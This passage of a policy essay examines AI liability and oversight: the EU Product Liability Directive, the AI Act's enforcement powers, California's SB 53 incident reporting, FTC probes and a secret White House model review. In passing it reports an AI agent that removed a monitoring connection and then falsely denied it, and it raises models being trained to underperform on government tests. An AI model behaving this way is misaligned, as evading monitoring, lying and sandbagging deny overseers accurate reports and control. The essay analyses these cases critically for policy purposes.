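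The defence is stronger for a failure that only an extremely unusual input could trigger. According to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm, but the defence contains no exception for AI. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile the two. Countries may also exclude the defence under certain conditions, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the 1985 rules.

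If the app runs on another developer's model and the model was at fault, the user can probably claim the full 9,000 euros from either company. The companies can then dispute who should bear the cost. This solves the problem of many contributors for the victim, though it doesn't settle who was to blame. For the harms it covers, the directive also forbids contracts that limit this liability, so neither company can own its product and disclaim liability for it in the terms of service.

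The directive covers death, injury, damage to property that is not purely for business, and loss of private data. It does not cover financial loss alone, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so an applicant refused a loan because of a faulty model cannot claim under it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses that an AI agent causes. A company that sells such an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable under the directive if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses their savings.

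Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over such losses when someone was at fault, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. She also notes that recent incidents with AI agents happened during testing, before any product was on sale. The new rules would help little in such cases, because a manufacturer can defend itself by proving that it had not yet put the product on the market or into service.

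*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament is divided over bringing such rules back. A Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, which nobody would call innovative. Opponents of new rules can point out that no court has yet decided a case under the revised Product Liability Directive.

### What regulators can demand

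A lawsuit begins only after someone is harmed, and only if that person can afford to sue. Regulators can ask questions earlier. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's technical documentation, including details of training and testing that the public summary leaves out. If the documents are not enough, or a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

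Unlike METR, the Commission can then order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and it can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of 20 billion euros, the maximum is 600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation.

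No fine or compelled evaluation under these rules is widely known so far. The powers are only four months old, and the Commission may request documents without announcing it. Jahangir reports growing doubts about whether regulators have the resources to enforce the Act.

California's SB 53 relies mainly on developers to report their own failures. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law recognises four kinds:

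- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

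A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. This makes the definition of a reportable incident very narrow. The theft of a leading model's weights would not qualify by itself if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and, as far as anyone has reported, cost far less than a billion dollars, so OpenAI may not have had to report it under this law.

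The agent that removed a monitoring connection and then falsely denied doing so comes closer to the fourth kind. But OpenAI could argue that the agent deceived a user rather than the company, and that the risk of catastrophe did not materially increase. OpenAI would itself be deciding a question that it has admitted it can't fully explain.

Reports of serious near misses are useful because they reveal a danger before anyone dies, which is why aviation authorities collect reports of near collisions. Supporters of the narrow definition can argue that it spares officials from trivial reports, but that is a good reason to exclude only minor faults. OpenAI disclosed both episodes anyway, but another developer might be free to keep similar ones secret. SB 53 also exempts the reports from public records requests, although the state will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

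The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on its much older authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency had demanded information from both companies in an investigation it began that summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said it had made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models.

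The FTC can bring a deception case without explaining how a model works, by comparing what a company told customers about its safeguards with what its staff knew. A company that advertised a safeguard its own tests had shown to be unreliable would have trouble defending itself, whatever caused the failure. The FTC can also order a company to delete a model that nobody has interpreted. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete facial recognition models the company had built from customers' photos without proper consent.

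The investigation has not established that either company did anything wrong. Subpoenas only compel answers, and a government can use them to pressure companies it dislikes. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the same administration ordered federal agencies to abandon its products after the dispute over military use. A regulator therefore needs to be accountable too, for example to a court that can reject an excessive demand or a legislature that can question the officials who made it.

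### Who checks the state

A dispute over how the White House reviews new models made that need clear. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that tells officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

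The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and the order cites none. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues the framework is voluntary in name only. Developers may well hesitate to refuse, since the government showed in June that it was willing to intervene. The Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic" federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5 and suggests it may have previewed how the order would work.

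The administration finished its AI review framework on 1 August but did not publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials showed it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The large companies could therefore prepare for rules their competitors had not seen. In a letter first reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework.

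On 1 September the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government records. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says it wanted the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the review. The group supports rigorous testing of advanced models but argues that officials could use secret rules to favour some companies and punish others.

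The government soon produced 132 pages of records, which *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found only "very partly" informative. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said the public still did not know which models the framework covers or whether developers may share them with other governments. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite its September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

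Officials have a good reason to keep the tests and their results secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them and avoid the "covered" label, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know who decides, how long a review lasts, which companies take part or how a developer can object. Courts regularly separate the secret parts of a document from the rest, as they do with trade secrets.

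The government's own testers may also not be independent. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carries an Associated Press report that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. Informal reporting leaves few records, so a court or congressional committee would struggle to find out whether political staff had influenced a finding.

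California's definition of an incident may be too narrow, but anyone can read it, find the gaps and ask legislators to change it. Nobody outside the selected companies and the government can do that with the White House framework. If officials delay one company's model and approve a rival's, the public can't tell whether they applied the same rule to both. A court asked to decide that question would first have to obtain the rule.
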